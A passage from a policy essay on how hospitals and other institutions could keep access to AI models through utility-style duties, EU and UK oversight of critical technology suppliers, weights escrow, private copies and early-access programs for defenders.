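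The other tool is a common technical interface for models, which would let a customer switch developers without rewriting its software. Regulators did something similar for telephone customers by letting them keep their numbers when they changed carriers. A hospital that switched would still have to check the new model's answers, which takes much longer than changing the connection.

American courts are unlikely to impose these duties under existing antitrust law. Under the essential-facilities doctrine, a monopolist must share something its competitors need and can't reasonably copy, but the Supreme Court said in 2004 that it had never recognized the doctrine. In 2009 it ruled that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell rivals wholesale internet connections on terms that let them compete. Antitrust cases also take years, and a hospital that loses access to a model needs a remedy within days.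 Congress would probably have to pass a new law to create these duties.

### Are AI companies enough like utilities?

Narechania and Sitaraman disagree with critics who say that AI changes too fast to regulate. They argue that the industry's structure is more stable than its technology, because chips and data centers will remain expensive whatever model runs on them. They add that waiting is risky, since by the time officials understand a technology, its owners may be powerful enough to block any rules.

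Events since 2024 support concerns about market concentration more in cloud computing than in models. Three companies still hold most of the cloud market, but the lead among open-weight models has passed from Meta to Chinese developers. A rule requiring notice would still work after such changes because it doesn't depend on how a model works or who is ahead, whereas a price formula might need revising with every major release.

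It is also doubtful that any model developer has a monopoly. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, written after DeepSeek's breakthrough, describes a small Chinese company matching or beating the largest American companies with far fewer resources. Grogan goes further and argues that training a large model gives a company no lasting advantage, partly because most of the training text comes from the public internet. Open-weight models are also close enough behind closed ones that general price controls on closed models are hard to justify.

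The case for a notice rule doesn't depend on monopoly. A hospital with ten suppliers to choose from can still be in trouble if its current one disappears overnight and checking a replacement takes three months. Although innkeepers competed with one another, English common law required them to take in any traveler who could pay, because someone refused a room at night couldn't easily go elsewhere.

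There is more evidence of market power in the businesses that developers depend on. Grogan notes that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which then became a major buyer of Amazon's cloud services and chips. Narechania and Sitaraman expect such ties to limit what open models can achieve, because a cloud company could favor its own or its partners' models over open ones running on the same machines.

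A stronger objection is that regulation protects the biggest companies. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that a rule may miss its target and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. OpenAI can afford lawyers, published price lists and a duplicate data center, but a startup with 20 employees probably can't. Regulators may also favor the dominant company. Until 1968, US regulators largely let AT&T forbid customers to connect other companies' devices to its network.

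Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the duties only to companies that many essential institutions depend on. They would then need a way to identify those companies, and European financial regulators already have one.

### How Europe and Britain oversee banks' suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. European authorities used these registers to decide which suppliers are critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Under the act, they must consider how much a supplier's failure would disrupt finance, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. These criteria come much closer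 to measuring dependence than a user count does.

The authorities named 19 companies in November 2025. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM among them, and others run data centers or networks, or sell specialized financial technology. None of the 19 was a specialist AI developer, though Google and Microsoft sell access to AI models through their clouds. That may change, because officials meeting in Paris on December 2, 2026 indicated that they expect to supervise specialist AI developers directly, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026).

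Designated suppliers can face audits, management reviews, demands for incident reports and possibly on-site inspections, according to Technology's Legal Edge. If an AI developer were designated, the public could learn what caused its outages, which AI companies rarely disclose.

Suppliers still don't have to follow the inspectors' advice. Under Article 42 of the act, a supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. The authorities can penalize a supplier that withholds information or refuses an inspection. If a supplier ignores a serious risk, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using its service. The order is meant to protect banks, but a bank that depends on the service would lose access to it.

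DORA also affects AI developers that nobody has designated. When a financial company buys a technology service for a critical function, the contract has to include an exit plan with a transition period, in which the supplier keeps the service running while the customer moves off it. An AI developer that wants these customers therefore has to accept a form of the notice duty.

Britain has a similar system. In January 2026, a committee of MPs said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, later told Computer Weekly that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury."

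The Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies as critical third parties in July. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported a second group, of financial data, software and payment companies, on November 17. By early December, none of the nine companies on the list was a specialist AI developer.

British regulators have firmer powers than the EU's. They can make and enforce rules for designated suppliers, according to the government's announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents. But the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says the regime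 covers only the resilience of services to British financial companies, and that banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans. A designated AI developer could therefore still raise its prices or turn down a small bank, and would not have to share its weights.

Banks' reliance on outside suppliers gives regulators good reason to look at AI developers next. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, those that matter most to a firm. Some of these systems probably don't use language models. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) reports that outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures of all kinds in the first annual figures under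 DORA.

Both regimes are weakest against a foreign government. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies, even though the list includes some of those companies' European subsidiaries. If the US Commerce Department sent another letter like the one in June, an American developer would have to obey it, whatever a regulator in Paris or London had approved.

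A health ministry could set up similar registers at little cost. Each hospital would list the AI services it uses, the essential tasks they support and how long it would take to replace each service. If 200 of 300 hospitals listed the same model for emergency triage and said they needed six months to replace it, the ministry would have much better evidence of dependence than a survey of AI use would provide.

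### Weights held in escrow

Software companies have used escrow for decades. A supplier leaves a copy of its source code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A closed AI developer could do the same with its weights, although this is still only an idea for the leading models.

The developer would have to deposit the weights along with the software that runs the model, its settings and any separate filters that block dangerous requests. Someone would have to load the deposited copy, give it the same questions as the live service and check that the answers match. A developer that releases six versions a year would have to do this six times.

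Escrow is best suited to bankruptcy, but even then customers would need a license that remains valid afterward. The weights could be among the failed company's most valuable property, and its creditors would want to sell them to one buyer. Customers would also need chips to run the model, and a hospital that ordered them only after the weights were released could be without the model for months.

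Giving 300 hospitals a copy each would make the weights almost as hard to control as publishing them would. A safer plan would release them to one operator that runs the service for everyone. Similarly, when a gas or electricity supplier fails in Britain, the regulator can appoint another company to take over its customers.

Escrow would not help in a two-hour outage, because nobody could confirm the failure, release the files and start the model in time. It would also offer limited protection against a foreign order. The US government could forbid an escrow company in the United States to send the weights abroad. If the company were in Switzerland, an American developer might need an export license to deposit them there. The escrow company would also be an attractive target for spies, because it would hold copies of several developers' most valuable files.

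### Copies on a customer's own machines

An institution that can't wait for a release could have the weights installed in advance. Since 2025, for example, Google has offered its Gemini models on machines in customers' own data centers, including machines with no internet connection. Grogan argues that a government should hold the weights because it then no longer has to depend on the supplier's policies, finances or employees' security clearances. That argument also applies to a copy installed in advance.

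A developer can give a hospital an encrypted copy of the weights that runs only on approved chips, so the hospital can use the model but can't copy it or train away its safeguards. How well this protects the hospital's access depends on who controls the keys. If the chips need a new key from the developer every month, the developer can still switch the model off, and a government can order it to do so. A hospital that buys a copy to secure its access should insist on a key that doesn't expire.

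That condition makes the copy more useful in a dispute and harder to stop if someone misuses it. A developer might accept this for a hospital that wants to summarize records, but not for a police force that wants to search millions of private messages.

Each additional copy also increases the risk of theft. If 50 institutions held the weights and each had an independent 1% chance of having them stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Encryption could lower that figure, but one successful theft would be enough to make the weights public. For the most dangerous models, a developer could reasonably limit private copies to a few well-guarded sites.

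A private copy of the model protects against a foreign order only if the developer installed it before the order was issued. That protection lasts only until the copy needs repairs or an update that the developer may no longer provide.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026 for a different reason: to give defenders a head start over criminals. Through Project Glasswing, the company kept the weights but let vetted organizations use its most capable models to look for flaws. Anthropic said the project had shown how quickly AI can find flaws and how hard it still is to verify and fix them (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's new plan to protect critical infrastructure*).

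Anthropic's next program, announced on October 8, is meant to help with the fixing. The company will provide models, threat research and on-site engineers to companies that already protect power grids, water utilities and similar systems. The first partners include the security companies CrowdStrike and Dragos, the equipment maker Rockwell Automation and consulting firms such as Deloitte. A small water utility benefits only if one of these companies works for it, and the smallest utilities may be the least able to hire one.

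Sabin points out that Anthropic has not explained how partners will test and install fixes without disrupting a utility's operations, or said who will pay for the computing. The company is also launching a free service that scans open-source software for flaws and suggests repairs. No person will review the reports before the software's maintainers receive them, so some will be wrong. Sorting real flaws from false alarms could become a large job for volunteers like those who maintained Log4j.

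The defenders' head start ends once attackers have comparable models. Early access also doesn't give defenders a right to the service. Anthropic decides who takes part and could end the program. The government could also cut off access, as happened with Mythos 5 in June.

### What each arrangement protects against

The table compares these arrangements for a hospital that uses an American developer's closed model. The last column shows to what extent each arrangement exists for generative AI.

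| Arrangement | Outage | Bankruptcy | Price rise | Foreign order | Misuse | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-style duties | Partly, through backup sites | Little, unless another company must take over | Yes, if the law covers prices | No | Depends on the exceptions allowed | Proposal |
| Oversight of critical suppliers | Partly, through inspections and planning | Partly, through exit plans | No | No | Little | In force for banks' suppliers, with no specialist AI developer designated |
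| Escrow | No | Yes, if someone has the chips and a valid license | No | Rarely | Yes, until the weights are released or stolen | Idea for leading closed models |
| Private copy | Yes, if the fault is at the developer | Yes, for the installed version | Yes, for the installed version if the contract fixes the price | Mostly, if installed beforehand with a lasting key | Weaker with every copy | Available for some models |
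| Early access for defenders | No | No | No | No | Yes, for a limited time | In use |

Some of these arrangements would work better together. A hospital given a year's notice of a withdrawal would have time to order chips, test a copy released from escrow and train its staff, but one given a week's notice would need a copy already running. A foreign order may come with no notice, as it did in June. So a hospital outside the United States that can't afford its own copy would need a tested fallback from a supplier in another country, or a way to do the work without AI.
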